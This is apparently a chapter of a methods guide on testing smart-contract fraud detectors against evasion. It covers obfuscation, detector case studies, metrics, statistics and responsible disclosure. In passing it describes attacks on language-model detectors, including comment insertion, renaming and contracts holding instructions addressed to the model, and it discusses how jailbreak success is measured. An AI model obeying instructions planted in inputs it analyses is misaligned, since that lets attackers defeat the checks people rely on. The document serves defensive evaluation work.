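In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the contracts and usually wrote the disguises. Live contracts and deployed detectors show what people do without a researcher's direction, but this evidence is harder to interpret because an outside observer rarely knows why someone wrote a contract in a particular way, or how many bad contracts a detector missed.

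### Who obfuscates live contracts

Yang and colleagues looked for obfuscated code among the 50,000 Ethereum contracts with the most transactions since 2021. They ran the decompiler Gigahorse on the 7,328 contracts without published source and measured its *code coverage*, the share of a program's blocks that Gigahorse could connect to the starting point. They counted a contract as obfuscated if coverage was below 90%. About 308 contracts met this criterion, or 4.2% of those without published source and 0.6% of the full 50,000. Together they held more than $37 million.

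Low coverage means a contract was difficult for Gigahorse to analyse, which can happen for innocent reasons such as compiler optimisation. Some contracts also seem to contain truly unreachable blocks. Coverage also would not reveal obfuscation that changes only names or data.

Yang and colleagues also studied 6,554 maximal extractable value (MEV) bots, contracts that traders use to profit from the order of transactions, for example by exploiting a price difference between two exchanges. About 12% of the bots needed deobfuscation, and Gigahorse's coverage was below 10% for six of the ten most active. Owners obfuscate their bots to hide trading strategies from competitors, and some hope to deter attackers. They would have these reasons even if no classifier existed, so the figures show how often a detector may encounter obfuscated code, but not how often someone is trying to evade a detector.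 A detector that treats obfuscation as a sign of theft would raise false alarms on such bots, so testers could use the ones that only trade as harmless controls.

The EVM lets a program compute the destination of a jump as it runs, but every valid destination must carry a marker. SKANF, the analyser Yang and colleagues built, recovers the hidden structure by listing all the marked positions and replacing each computed jump with an explicit choice among them. The median obfuscated bot had 172 marked positions. Coverage rose to 100% for five of the six heavily obfuscated bots in the top ten, and the share of all bots with coverage below 50% fell from 5% to under 0.4%.

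These gains are partly automatic, because connecting a jump to every possible destination makes almost every block look reachable. The exploits are better evidence that the recovered structure is useful. SKANF flagged 1,046 bots as vulnerable and produced working exploits for 394 of them on a local copy of Ethereum, including 178 that depended on the recovered jumps. A contract detector could use the same method to normalise its input, but its developers would need to retrain it because the new graph contains many jumps that never happen.

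Obfuscation did not always protect the bots. Yang and colleagues identified 36 bots that thieves had already robbed, and 14 of them were obfuscated. SKANF flagged 27 of the 36, while Mythril and two similar tools flagged none.

### FinDet on known attacks

Liu and colleagues' detector, FinDet, looks for attack contracts using only their bytecode. It translates the bytecode into sentences, and a language model then summarises the contract as a whole and each of its functions. FinDet also traces whether anything an outsider can control, such as the payment sent with a call, can affect an operation that moves money.

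The language model then receives six prompts. Three contain the information about the whole contract and three the details of its functions. Within each group, one prompt is neutral, one hints that the contract is malicious and one hints that it is benign. For each prompt, the model assigns probabilities to four labels: adversarial, suspicious, uncertain and benign. FinDet gives more weight to answers that concentrate on one label, using

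> weight = 1 / (H + 0.000001), where H = −Σ p log p.

H is the entropy of the four probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. In each answer, the labels get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from most to least probable. FinDet adds up the weighted points and flags the contract if the first two labels together have more than half the total.

The misleading hints seem to reduce false positives. Using only the two neutral prompts raised the false-positive rate from 4.8% to 9.1% and left recall almost unchanged. Giving the translated sentences directly to the model, without the other analysis, raised the false-positive rate to 57%.

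Liu and colleagues tested FinDet on random samples from 455 attack contracts and 20,000 benign ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.937 and its recall was 92.3%. In a separate test on nine attack types, its balanced accuracy was 0.923 and its recall was 89.5%, compared with recall of 34% for *LookAhead* and 49% for Skyeye. The researchers tested *LookAhead* and Skyeye on each type after training them only on the others. FinDet has no training stage of its own from which to exclude a type, and its language model's training data may include public accounts of the same thefts, so the comparison is less even than the recall figures suggest.

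FinDet's robustness test is also weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't show how FinDet would respond to edited bytecode. Liu and colleagues simulated attackers who publish harmless source code that doesn't match their bytecode but still passes a block explorer's check, by setting a feature called Verified to "true" for every attack contract. Recall fell from 64.8% to 40.4% for LookAhead and from 81.3% to 78.7% for Skyeye, which implies evasion rates of at least 38% and 3%. FinDet's results did not change because it doesn't use this feature, which shows an advantage of relying on bytecode alone.

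### Ten days of new contracts

For a field test, Liu and colleagues collected contracts deployed on BNB Smart Chain, another blockchain that runs EVM bytecode, between 18 and 27 April 2025. Excluding contracts that had already self-destructed left 13,210. FinDet flagged all five attack contracts that others had publicly reported. Liu and colleagues also had experts check a random sample of contracts, which uncovered more attack contracts. The paper's main account lists 29 that nobody had documented, but its abstract gives "20+", and according to its introduction only five of the 29 were previously undisclosed.

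These results show that FinDet can find attack contracts outside its original dataset, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform in service. The researchers collected the bytecode after deployment, although FinDet is meant to work before deployment. Excluding self-destructed contracts may also have removed some attacks, since an attacker has little use for the contract after the theft. The paper doesn't report how many alarms FinDet raised. If the false-positive rate was still 4.8%, there were about 640 false alarms in ten days.

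Experts can confirm an alarm by examining the flagged contract. To count missed attacks, they would have to examine the contracts that the detector passed, and there are usually too many. If FinDet passed 12,500 contracts and experts found no attacks in a random sample of 300, up to about 1% of the passed contracts could still be attacks, at 95% confidence. That would be about 125 misses, several times the number of attacks that the field test confirmed.

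Researchers often estimate recall from publicly reported attacks instead, but the five in this test are too few for a reliable estimate. A detector with 65% recall, like *LookAhead* in the laboratory test, would have a 12% chance of catching all five.

Public reports may also be a poor sample of attacks. Yang and colleagues searched 65.8 million transactions sent to MEV bots for cases where an unfamiliar contract called a bot and tokens then left the bot. They narrowed the 164,404 candidates to 104 calls that only a particular exchange should have made, and confirmed by hand that all 104 were attacks. Only three had been publicly known, so a test that relied on public reports would have left out the other 101. The search was limited to one pattern, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many attacks it missed.

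Labelling every contract in a small sample makes it possible to measure recall within that sample. *TrapHunter* (2026), which introduces a detector of tokens with hidden traps, did this for 48 contracts from about 20 hours of Ethereum activity. The detector had 100% recall and 80.6% precision. High recall was easier to achieve because every malicious contract contained several traps and the detector only had to find one. The recall figure also doesn't measure how many traps the detector would miss in contracts outside the sample.

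### Detectors already in service

The monitoring service Forta has published several figures for its own detectors, and these are best treated as a vendor's claims. Forta says that its opcode-based model flagged the attack on Team Finance an hour before the theft, the one on DFX Finance six minutes before, and the one on Olympus DAO two minutes before. The three protocols lost about $23.6 million in total. These examples suggest that the model can give useful warnings, but its recall and false-positive rate can't be calculated from a list of successes.

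Forta also claims 70% recall on attacks publicly disclosed in October 2023, and 100% precision in a random sample of protocols. The precision figure has a 90% confidence interval of 95% to 100%, which is consistent with roughly 45 to 60 cases without an error. Forta counts an alert only if it involves the protocol's own address. That makes sense for a protocol team estimating how often alerts will interrupt it, but it gives little indication of how the detector would perform in a wallet that has to judge every contract its users encounter.

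Forta claims only that a later version of the detector catches "a majority" of exploits. It adds that 83% of attacked protocols would have received no false alerts in the 60 days before the attack.

Outside researchers have compared their own detectors with Forta's. *Beyond the Public Mempool* reports that its detector found 21% more malicious contracts than Forta's machine-learning detector, with fewer false alerts. It bases its claim that the new model resists evasion on an analysis of the model's features. In *GenDetect* (2026), Forta's false-positive rate was more than 16 times that of the paper's own detector. But the researchers had retrained Forta's model on their benchmark, so this result doesn't describe the live service. The two detectors also perform different tasks, since Forta's model classifies contracts, while *GenDetect* classifies transactions and can use what the contract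 actually did. *SEASONED*, which gives a recall figure for Forta, also presents a rival detector.

No one seems to have published an adaptive test of Forta's live detector, and independent evaluations of wallet-screening products are at least as hard to find.

### Telling adaptation from drift

Yang and colleagues describe a possible case of attackers responding to a defence. Most of the 104 attacks on MEV bots used malicious tokens, which called the bot when its owner tried to trade them. Bot owners could protect themselves by checking that a token followed the usual standard. A newer kind of attack used ordinary tokens and put the malicious code at an address that received a refund from the trade. This would get past a token check, but Yang and colleagues don't show that attackers changed method because of one. A token check is also a fixed rule, so the case is weak evidence of how attackers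 respond to a learned classifier.

Inferring adaptation from a fall in a detector's performance is even harder. *CLEP* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) reports that a vulnerability detector's precision was 0.92 on contracts written for Solidity versions before 0.5 but 0.65 on those for version 0.7. The paper describes attackers who keep inventing new forms of reentrancy, but most reentrancy flaws are probably honest mistakes rather than attempts at evasion.

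The drop may not show a single detector becoming outdated, because the two figures match the results for Peculiar, a detector that Chen and colleagues trained separately for each version. The older contracts also came from a different dataset with different labels. The version 0.7 data included only 275 vulnerable contracts, and 20% of the data was used for training, so the model probably learned from about 55 of them. Any of these differences could have lowered precision, as could the changes in Solidity.

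A tester could isolate the effect of the language version by freezing one trained detector, translating the same vulnerable and repaired contracts into each version, and confirming that the flaws can still be exploited. If precision still fell with the threshold and the proportion of vulnerable contracts unchanged, the language change would be a likely cause.

Detecting adaptation takes a different control, namely bad contracts whose authors had no reason to respond to the detector. Suppose a wallet on one blockchain introduces a detector in June. A tester later runs a frozen copy of it on scams from before and after, and on similar scams from a second blockchain where nobody uses the detector:

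| Scams | Recall in May | Recall in September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain with the detector | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| Blockchain without it | 88% | 80% | −8 points |

Adaptation lowered recall by an estimated 12 points. This is the 20-point drop on the first blockchain minus the 8-point drop on the second, where scammers had nothing to adapt to. The estimate assumes that ordinary drift would have been the same on both blockchains and that scammers didn't reuse the edited contracts on the second one. Reuse would make the estimate too low. The tester should also apply the same labelling rules and delay to both months, because recent scams that nobody has reported yet are missing from the count.

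Tracking individual scammers may provide more direct evidence, because a blockchain keeps every version they deploy. If a scammer's contracts start to score lower soon after one triggers an alarm, and scores don't fall for similar scammers whose contracts triggered none, adaptation becomes a much more likely explanation.

Drift detectors, which look for inputs unlike the training data, can't settle the question. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot studied attacks on Windows and Android malware detection. The attacks had to fool a classifier and also avoid being among the 500 samples that a drift detector chose for human review. Some did both. Against one drift detector, very large changes to the malware were less successful because they made it look unusual. Drift alarms may therefore miss an adaptive attacker, and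 a new compiler could set off many of them.

### Evasion by timing and by splitting the attack

Attackers can sometimes evade a detector without editing the code it examines. They can publish misleading source code, as in the FinDet test, or send a few ordinary transactions before deploying an attack contract so the account looks less suspicious. They can also keep the contract out of the public queue by submitting it through a private channel.

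A correct alarm is of little use if it comes too late. Testers should therefore report *timely recall*:

> timely recall at t seconds = attacks with an alarm at least t seconds before the theft ÷ all attacks.

If a protocol needs five minutes to respond, Forta's alerts for Team Finance and DFX Finance would count as timely, but its alert for Olympus DAO and any alert for an attack that runs during deployment would not. Forta reports that it gave an 11-minute warning before a $16 million theft from the protocol Curio in March 2024. That would have been enough time for a five-minute response if someone had been ready to act. Forta acknowledges that counting only early alerts lowers its recall.

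Timing matters even more for detectors that use transaction history. *Improving the Accuracy of Transaction-Based Ponzi Detection on Ethereum* excluded contracts that were active for less than a day, on the grounds that a Ponzi scheme that short had failed. Its results therefore don't cover a scammer who deliberately finishes within hours. The paper argues that fake transactions are an expensive way to fool such a detector, at an average of about $14 each when it was written, but a scammer who stops early avoids that cost.

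Attackers can also split an attack across several contracts, each of which looks harmless alone. FinDet missed some proxies for this reason. A test that scores each contract separately could overlook this weakness, or could count a miss when the detector had flagged another part of the same attack. The tester should treat all the contracts in an attack as one case, present them in their original order, and count the attack as caught if any of them triggers a timely alarm. The tester should group harmless contracts the same way, since a larger group has more chances to cause a false alarm.

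### Testing a live detector responsibly

Testers should do as much as possible offline, ideally with a copy of the detector and an isolated private fork. They should never put a working scam or attack contract on a public blockchain, because other people could use or copy it. If the product accepts only the addresses of deployed contracts, testers can ask the vendor for a test version that reads from the fork.

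On a private fork, information such as an account's reputation may be missing or out of date, so the result may apply only to the part of the product that analyses code.

Before sending queries to a live service, the tester should get written permission that covers the number and rate of queries, the types of contract, and what the vendor may do with the submitted contracts. If the vendor adds them to its training data, the detector could change during the test. If queries are limited, the tester should run most of the search on a surrogate model.

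Tests of live products need a control for the original contracts that laboratory tests don't. A live product may flag a known scam only because its address or exact bytecode is on a blocklist. If an edited copy then passes, the edit may appear to have fooled the classifier even though the classifier never detected the original. The tester should first submit the unedited bytecode at a new address on the fork, and ask the vendor to turn off any list of known bytecode. An evasion counts against the classifier only if the classifier flags the unedited copy and passes the edited one.

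Vendors can update a product without announcing it, so the tester should record the date and time, the model version, the threshold if known, the block number and the full response for every query. Submitting the same small set of unedited contracts at the start, middle and end of the test helps detect changes. If the verdicts on that set change, the tester shouldn't combine results from before and after the change.

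The tester should give the vendor the evading contracts before publication and allow time for a fix. Yang and colleagues contacted the owners of vulnerable bots through a blockchain messaging service and withheld the bots' addresses unless an attack had already made the flaw public. A published report on a detector can give the evasion rate and the general types of edit without including working examples. If the vendor releases a fix in the meantime, the report should give separate, dated results for the old and new versions.

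## How to calculate and report an evasion rate

A test produces a list of contracts, edited variants and verdicts. The same list can yield an evasion rate from 15% to 66%, depending on what the tester counts and what they divide the count by.

In an invented example, a tester has 200 malicious contracts. The detector catches 170 of them (85%) at a threshold where it also flags 1% of benign contracts. An attacker makes 20 edited variants of each of the 170 and submits all 3,400. The detector passes 510 variants, which come from 102 contracts. The tester then replays the attacks and finds that at least one passing variant still steals funds for 68 of the 102 contracts. For the other 34, every passing variant no longer works.

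| Figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 510 of 3,400 variants | How often a single variant passes, working or not |
| 60% | 102 of 170 caught contracts | How often 20 tries produce a pass, working or not |
| 66% | (102 + 30) of 200 contracts | Share of all contracts with a passing version, including the 30 missed from the start |
| 40% | 68 of 170 caught contracts | Evasion rate: how often 20 tries turn a caught contract into a working one that passes |
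| 51% | (170 − 68) of 200 contracts | Robust recall: share of all contracts still caught after the attack |

The 15% is the success rate of an attacker who submits one variant at random and gives up if the detector flags it. It is a poor guide to how often an attacker succeeds with 20 tries. If every variant had an independent 15% chance of passing, about 96% of the contracts would have at least one passing variant (1 − 0.85²⁰). Only 60% did, so the passes were concentrated in contracts that were easy to disguise.

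The 60% figure counts 34 broken contracts as successes. The 66% figure does too, and it also includes 30 contracts that the detector missed without any edits, so it mixes ordinary misses with the effect of the attack. If the broken contracts are not counted as successes, 98 of 200 contracts (49%) get through, which is 100% minus robust recall.

A report should give robust recall first, next to ordinary recall and the false-positive rate, as in "At a 1% false-positive rate, recall fell from 85% to at most 51%." The evasion rate, here 40%, should come second because on its own it can make a weak detector look better than it is. A detector that catches only 10 of the 200 contracts, and still catches all 10 after the attack, has an evasion rate of zero and a robust recall of 5%.

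The 34 contracts with only broken variants should stay in the denominator as failed attacks. Removing them would give an evasion rate of 68 of 136, or 50%, as if the attacker had never tried to disguise them. Repairing the faulty edit and searching those contracts again is also worthwhile, because the broken variants used up part of their search budget.

A search magnifies errors in the validity check. Suppose the replay wrongly accepts 5% of broken variants, and each of the 34 contracts has five passing variants. The chance of at least one mistake per contract is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. That would add about eight false evasions and raise the reported rate from 40% to about 45%.

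Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a similar problem in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. If a judge recognises a share *s* of real successes and wrongly accepts a share *f* of failures, and the true success rate is *a*, then

> expected measured rate = s × a + f × (1 − a).

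In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. A tester who compares detectors or attacks should therefore check the replay's errors separately for each one.

### Fix the threshold first, then count false alarms

The tester should choose the threshold before the attack, using benign contracts that appear nowhere else in the test. Suppose the tester sees the 51% and lowers the threshold until the detector catches 70% of the contracts, which raises the false-positive rate to 5%. The detector catches more only because it flags more of everything, not because it recognises theft better. The 70% is also too high, because the attacker chose those variants to pass at the old threshold and would have kept searching at the new one.

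*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists "biased parameter selection" among ten recurring mistakes in machine learning for security. Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results is an example.

Estimating a false-positive rate precisely requires a large sample of benign contracts. Ten false alarms in 1,000 contracts give a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 false alarms in 10,000 contracts, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

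The choice of benign contracts can matter more than their number. Zhang, He and colleagues tested SMARTCAT on the 8,000 most active contracts they could find and got two false alarms, a rate of 0.025%. They estimate that Ethereum gets about 39,000 new contracts a day, so that rate would produce roughly 490 false alarms in 50 days. When they ran SMARTCAT on Ethereum and a second blockchain for 50 days, it raised 14 alarms in total. Active contracts evidently trigger false alarms in SMARTCAT more often than typical new ones do. The reverse could be true for another detector, so the benign sample should resemble the contracts the detector will screen.

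A detector could withstand obfuscation simply by flagging every obfuscated contract, so the tester should report a separate false-positive rate for benign obfuscated contracts, such as the trading bots described earlier. These false alarms can have little effect on the overall false-positive rate. If the detector flags 30% of obfuscated benign contracts, and these make up 1% of all benign contracts, they add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate. The tester should also apply the attacker's edits to ordinary benign contracts and report how many the detector then flags.

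Any defence added later requires a new count of false positives. Sun and colleagues did this for their defence that removes comments and preprocessor instructions. The false-positive rate fell from 36.2% to 29.8% for GPT-4o but rose from 16.8% to 18.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, whose detection rate also rose, as described earlier.

### What an alarm is worth when theft is rare

Half of a typical test set is malicious, but very few live contracts are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) calls it the base rate fallacy when researchers ignore this imbalance in interpreting their results. If *b* is the share of contracts that are malicious, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, then

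> precision = R × b ÷ (R × b + F × (1 − b)).

Suppose 100 of 100,000 new contracts are malicious and all 100 authors carry out the attack in the example:

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious contracts flagged | 85 | 51 |
| Malicious contracts missed | 15 | 49 |
| Benign contracts flagged | 999 | 999 |
| Precision | 7.8% | 4.9% |

Missed thefts more than triple, but total alarms fall only from 1,084 to 1,050, so someone watching the volume of alarms would probably not notice.

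A balanced test set would hide almost all of this. With 200 malicious and 200 benign contracts, the same detector's precision would fall only from 98.8% before the attack to 98.1% after it.

The effect on published figures can be just as large. In *PhishingHook*, De Rosa and colleagues reported a precision of 94% for the random forest on a test set that was about half phishing contracts. They found 17,455 labelled phishing contracts among roughly 4 million, or 0.44%. If only 0.44% of the test set were phishing contracts, precision would be about 7%, assuming the same recall and the false-positive rate of about 5.5% estimated earlier. This estimate is rough because some unlabelled contracts are surely scams and a few bytecodes account for many of the deployments.

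Readers should also check what a paper means by precision. Zhang, He and colleagues report a precision of 99.975% for SMARTCAT, but this is the share of benign contracts that the detector passed (7,998 of 8,000), which is usually called specificity. On their whole dataset, 77 of the detector's 79 alarms were correct, a precision of 97.5%. In service, its precision would depend on the proportion of benign contracts it scanned.

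A report should give precision for two or three plausible base rates, since the real one is usually uncertain. The calculation also assumes that every malicious author adapts. If only half do, the detector catches about 68 of the 100 contracts instead of 51.

### Evasion against query budget

An evasion rate applies to a particular number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%. The first method had 392 tries per prompt and was credited with a success if the best-scoring response succeeded. The second was judged on one final response per prompt. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages measure different things.

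A budget curve avoids the problem by showing the result at every number of queries up to the limit. The example might give these points:

| Queries per contract | Contracts evaded | Evasion rate | Robust recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 8% | 78% |
| 5 | 38 | 22% | 66% |
| 10 | 52 | 31% | 59% |
| 20 | 68 | 40% | 51% |

The last ten queries added 16 evasions, so a larger query budget would probably have produced more. The 22% evasion rate might apply to a wallet that blocks an address after five submissions, but only if the attacker can't switch addresses.

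When the attacker prepares all the variants in advance, as here, the order of submission is arbitrary. The tester should then average over random orders. If *c* of a contract's 20 variants are working evasions, the chance that *k* of them drawn at random include at least one is

> 1 − C(20 − c, k) ÷ C(20, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding these chances over all contracts gives the expected number of evasions at budget k. A search that learns from each answer has a natural order, so its curve comes directly from the log.

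The average number of queries per successful search understates how many queries an attacker needs per evasion, because it leaves out failed searches. Suppose the attacker stops each search at the first working evasion, and the 68 successful searches average seven queries each, or 476 in total. The 102 failed searches use 20 queries each, or 2,040 in total. The attacker then makes 2,516 queries to find 68 evasions, about 37 per evasion.

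The report should give computing time and human labour beside the curve, because query counts don't measure most of the work behind attacks such as Sun and colleagues' transferred strings. These need only one query per function for each type of edit.

### Results by edit family and for the best attack

Suppose eight of the 20 variants insert code, six reorder instructions and six replace instructions with equivalent ones. Inserting code evades the detector for 41 contracts (24%), replacing instructions for 33 (19%) and reordering them for 17 (10%). The overall evasion rate is still 40%, because an attacker needs only one of the three methods to work on each contract.

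The overall rate always lies between the best single family's rate and the sum of all the families' rates, depending on how often the families succeed on the same contracts. In Sun and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini, the best of the five edits evaded detection 28.1% of the time, and the five rates added up to 96%. An attacker who could choose among the five edits evaded detection 44.0% of the time.

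The report should include the evasion rate for each attack family, which developers can use to find what to repair, and the overall rate, which buyers need. An attacker who tries three families also makes more attempts than one who tries a single family. Before concluding that variety helps, the tester should give the best family all 20 tries and compare its rate with the overall rate.

A family name such as "comment insertion" covers many possible edits, so the report should describe where and how the tester applied them. In their main test, Sun and colleagues put a comment at the top of each function and evaded Llama 3.1 8B 42.0% of the time. Placing the comment after the function raised the rate to 74.9%, and placing it in the middle lowered the rate to 22.9%.

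### Copies and near-copies

Many Ethereum contracts are duplicates. *Vandal* (2018), the paper on the decompiler of the same name, counted 7.4 million deployed contracts but only 141,000 distinct bytecodes. Removing exact copies is easy, but it leaves many contracts that differ only in an address or a constant.

Qin and colleagues group such near-copies by a fingerprint of the bytecode. They strip the compiler's metadata and delete the numbers that the code pushes onto its stack. Contracts whose remaining bytecode is identical go into one group. A looser fingerprint also ignores differences such as the size of the pushed number, but it merges contracts only if their lengths are similar. After removing exact copies, they had 772,736 contracts, which fell into 333,062 groups.

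Near-copies cause two errors. One is the overlap between training and test data mentioned earlier. *Vulnerability-Hunter* (2024) found it in a widely used collection, where the same contract appears in several source files. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026) also reports duplicates and inconsistent labels in existing public datasets. Such overlap inflates ordinary recall, and it could also raise the evasion rate if a small edit breaks the match with the training copy.

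The remedy is to assign whole groups to either training or testing. Edited variants must go in the same set as their original, which matters when developers train on evading examples. Inserting a single instruction changes a contract's fingerprint, so fingerprints can't be used to match variants to their originals. The tester should instead record which contract each variant came from.

The other error is counting one design many times. Suppose 40 of the 170 caught contracts are copies of one scam. The usual calculation counts each copy separately and gives 68 evasions in 170 contracts, or 40%. Counting the copies as one design leaves 131 designs. If all 40 copies evaded detection, the rate is 29 in 131, or 22%. If all 40 were still caught after the attack, the rate is 68 in 131, or 52%.

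Counting by design is the better default for judging a detector. Counting by deployment can still help estimate how many live contracts would evade it, because scammers deploy the same design repeatedly. A report that uses both counts should label each one.

### Missing verdicts and repeated runs

Some contracts get no verdict because a tool crashes, a request times out or a language model refuses to answer. Sun and colleagues count refusals and unreadable answers as failed evasions, which is right only if the surrounding system blocks any contract it can't classify.

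Suppose the detector gave no verdict on the edited versions of 10 of the 102 contracts that count as still caught. Robust recall is 51% if the system blocks contracts without a verdict and 46% if it passes them. A tester who doesn't know which the system does should report both figures. Schefold used this method for the missing responses in *The Deception Delta* and found that the main result barely changed.

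Removing refusals from the data is risky because the attack may have caused them, and a refusal could be what the attacker wants. All 16 refusals in Schefold's study came from Grok 4, and 15 of them were on the two contracts that contained instructions addressed to the model. Grok 4 refused in 43% of its runs on one of these contracts.

Detectors whose answers vary between runs on the same contract need further controls. If a detector flags a certain contract 95% of the time, whatever the edits, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 variants will pass by luck. Submitting the *unedited* contract 20 times would work equally well. Chouldechova and colleagues found that resubmitting unedited inputs can be a hard baseline to beat. They sent unmodified harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the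 prompts. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method on the same model, although with a different judge.

The tester should therefore resubmit each unedited contract as many times as the attacker submits variants, then test any variant that passes in several fresh runs. How to count the results depends on how the detector is used. One lucky pass is enough to defeat an automated check that runs once before code goes live. If every victim's wallet runs the detector again, the useful figure is the share of runs in which the chosen variant passes.

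The search may also be random. Sun and colleagues repeated their renaming attack on Llama 3.1 8B with three different sets of sample functions. The evasion rate averaged 31.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 percentage points, whereas the single run in their main results reached 43.5%. A report should give the spread between searches and, for the strongest attacker, count a contract as evaded if any of the searches succeeds on it.

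Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging repeated answers for each test item before calculating the uncertainty. In his example, asking twice instead of once cuts the variance of the final score by a third, and more repetition can cut it by at most two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of items. He also warns against lowering a model's temperature just to reduce noise, since that changes the system under test.

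### Uncertainty by contract

Variants of one contract tend to pass or fail together, so the 3,400 variants are not independent. Treating them as independent gives the 15% figure a margin of error of ±1.2 percentage points. Grouping them by contract widens the margin to between ±1.8 points, if each of the 102 contracts has five passing variants, and ±4.8 points, if a few contracts account for most of the passes.

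Miller found differences of this size in real tests of language models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. He suggests reporting the number of groups beside the number of items, which here means "3,400 variants of 170 contracts".

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the right grouping depends on how researchers drew the sample or designed the experiment. The tester in the example sampled contracts and then generated variants, so the contract is the natural unit. If the tester had sampled scam operations and taken all their contracts, the natural unit would be the operation.

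For the evasion rate itself, each contract contributes one yes or no. The Wilson interval suits such data. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of contracts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

> [ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

The interval is 33% to 48% for 68 evasions in 170 contracts, and 44% to 58% for a robust recall of 102 in 200. These intervals account only for random variation in which contracts were sampled. They don't account for evasions that the search missed, so the evasion rate under the best permitted edits may be higher than 48%.

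There is no simple formula for the uncertainty in more complicated figures, such as the expected evasions at a given budget. The tester can instead draw 200 contracts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keep each contract's variants and verdicts together. Recalculating the figure for a few thousand such draws shows how much it varies.

The level at which results are grouped for resampling can change a conclusion. Resampling individual runs gave Schefold an interval of 17.2 to 22.8 points for the drop in detection. Resampling whole combinations of model, contract and prompt widened the interval to between 14.2 and 25.7 points. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the contracts themselves were treated as a sample.

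When a small test finds no evasions, the textbook 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), has a margin of zero, even though the true evasion rate is still uncertain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals of this type are unreliable for small tests and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals by default for yes-or-no results.

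SMARTCAT missed none of the 20 obfuscated contracts in its robustness test. If the true evasion rate were *e*, the chance of seeing no evasions in 20 contracts would be (1 − *e*)²⁰. This chance stays above 5% until *e* reaches 13.9%, so the result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 14% at one-sided 95% confidence. The two-sided 95% Wilson interval reaches 16%. Ruling out a rate above 5% at one-sided 95% confidence requires 59 contracts without an evasion, and ruling out a rate above 1% requires 299.

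SMARTCAT missed seven real attack contracts in its main test, two of which used obfuscation that calculates function selectors at runtime.

### Comparing two detectors

A detector can look more robust by its evasion rate and still catch fewer contracts after the attack. Suppose detector B catches 120 of the same 200 contracts at the same false-positive rate as the detector in the example, A. The attack evades B on 36 of those 120, so B's evasion rate is 30%, compared with 40% for A. After the attack, A still catches 102 contracts, while B catches 84.

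B's rate is lower partly because B never caught many of the difficult contracts. Comparing the detectors on the contracts that both catch removes this advantage. Suppose there are 110 of these:

| | B evaded | B not evaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A evaded | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| A not evaded | 14 | 68 | 82 |
| Total | 34 | 76 | 110 |

On the contracts that both detectors catch, A's evasion rate is 25% and B's is 31%, which reverses their order. Only the 22 contracts on which the outcomes differ provide evidence of a difference between the detectors. Miller recommends calculating uncertainty from paired differences because the same items are usually hard for both systems. The difference is 5.5 percentage points, with a margin of about ±8.3 points, so the test doesn't show which detector is harder to evade on these contracts.

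The shared set leaves out the 60 contracts that only A catches, and these matter to a buyer, so the report should also give robust recall on all 200 contracts. The attacker needs the same budget against each detector and a separate search for each, because reusing variants developed against A would favour B.

### Whether to publish working variants

An evasion counts only if the variant still steals, and outsiders can't confirm this unless the testers publish the variant's code. Publishing the code also lets other developers test their detectors on the same inputs.

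Schefold released all 13 contracts from *The Deception Delta*, along with the tests, prompts and model responses. He says the contracts were never on a public blockchain, use techniques already seen in real scams, and come with instructions for local testing only. Keeping the original set unchanged also lets researchers run the same test on later models.

Publishing a working variant may give thieves a finished tool. Anyone can deploy it within minutes, and victims usually can't recover their money. Schefold's argument that the techniques are already known is weaker for variants that a search has tuned to a particular detector, because a thief may already have the scam and lack only a version that evades detection. Publication also makes the test less useful, because developers can train on the variants and then report good results on them.

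The danger of an evasion depends on the type of contract. An attack contract written for one protocol is of little use once that protocol fixes the flaw, unless others have copied the flawed code. A phishing contract works on new victims indefinitely. The danger also depends on whether anyone relies on the detector, since a thief gains much less by evading a research model that nobody has deployed.

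A sensible default is to withhold working variants of reusable scams and any variant that evades a detector in use. The tester can still publish the verdict for every contract and attempt, the general edit families, the replay procedure and the results of the controls. Detailed logs are especially valuable because readers usually can't correct a badly defined success rate from the summary alone, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. Vendors and a few independent researchers can receive the variants privately. If the tester publishes a cryptographic hash of each file, those researchers can confirm that they have the same variants the tester used. This slows replication and gives the tester some control over who can check the work, so at least one recipient should have no connection to the tester or the vendor.

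### A one-page reporting template

The right-hand column uses the invented example. Where the example above left a detail open, the entry is also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Name, version, dates of test, full preprocessing included |
| Intended use | Wallet warning before a user signs; contracts without a verdict are blocked |
| Threshold | Fixed before the attack on separate benign contracts |
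| False positives, ordinary contracts | 100 of 10,000: 1.0% (95% interval 0.8–1.2%) |
| False positives, obfuscated benign contracts | 60 of 200: 30% (24–37%) |
| False positives, benign contracts after the attacker's edits | Number flagged, number tested, interval |
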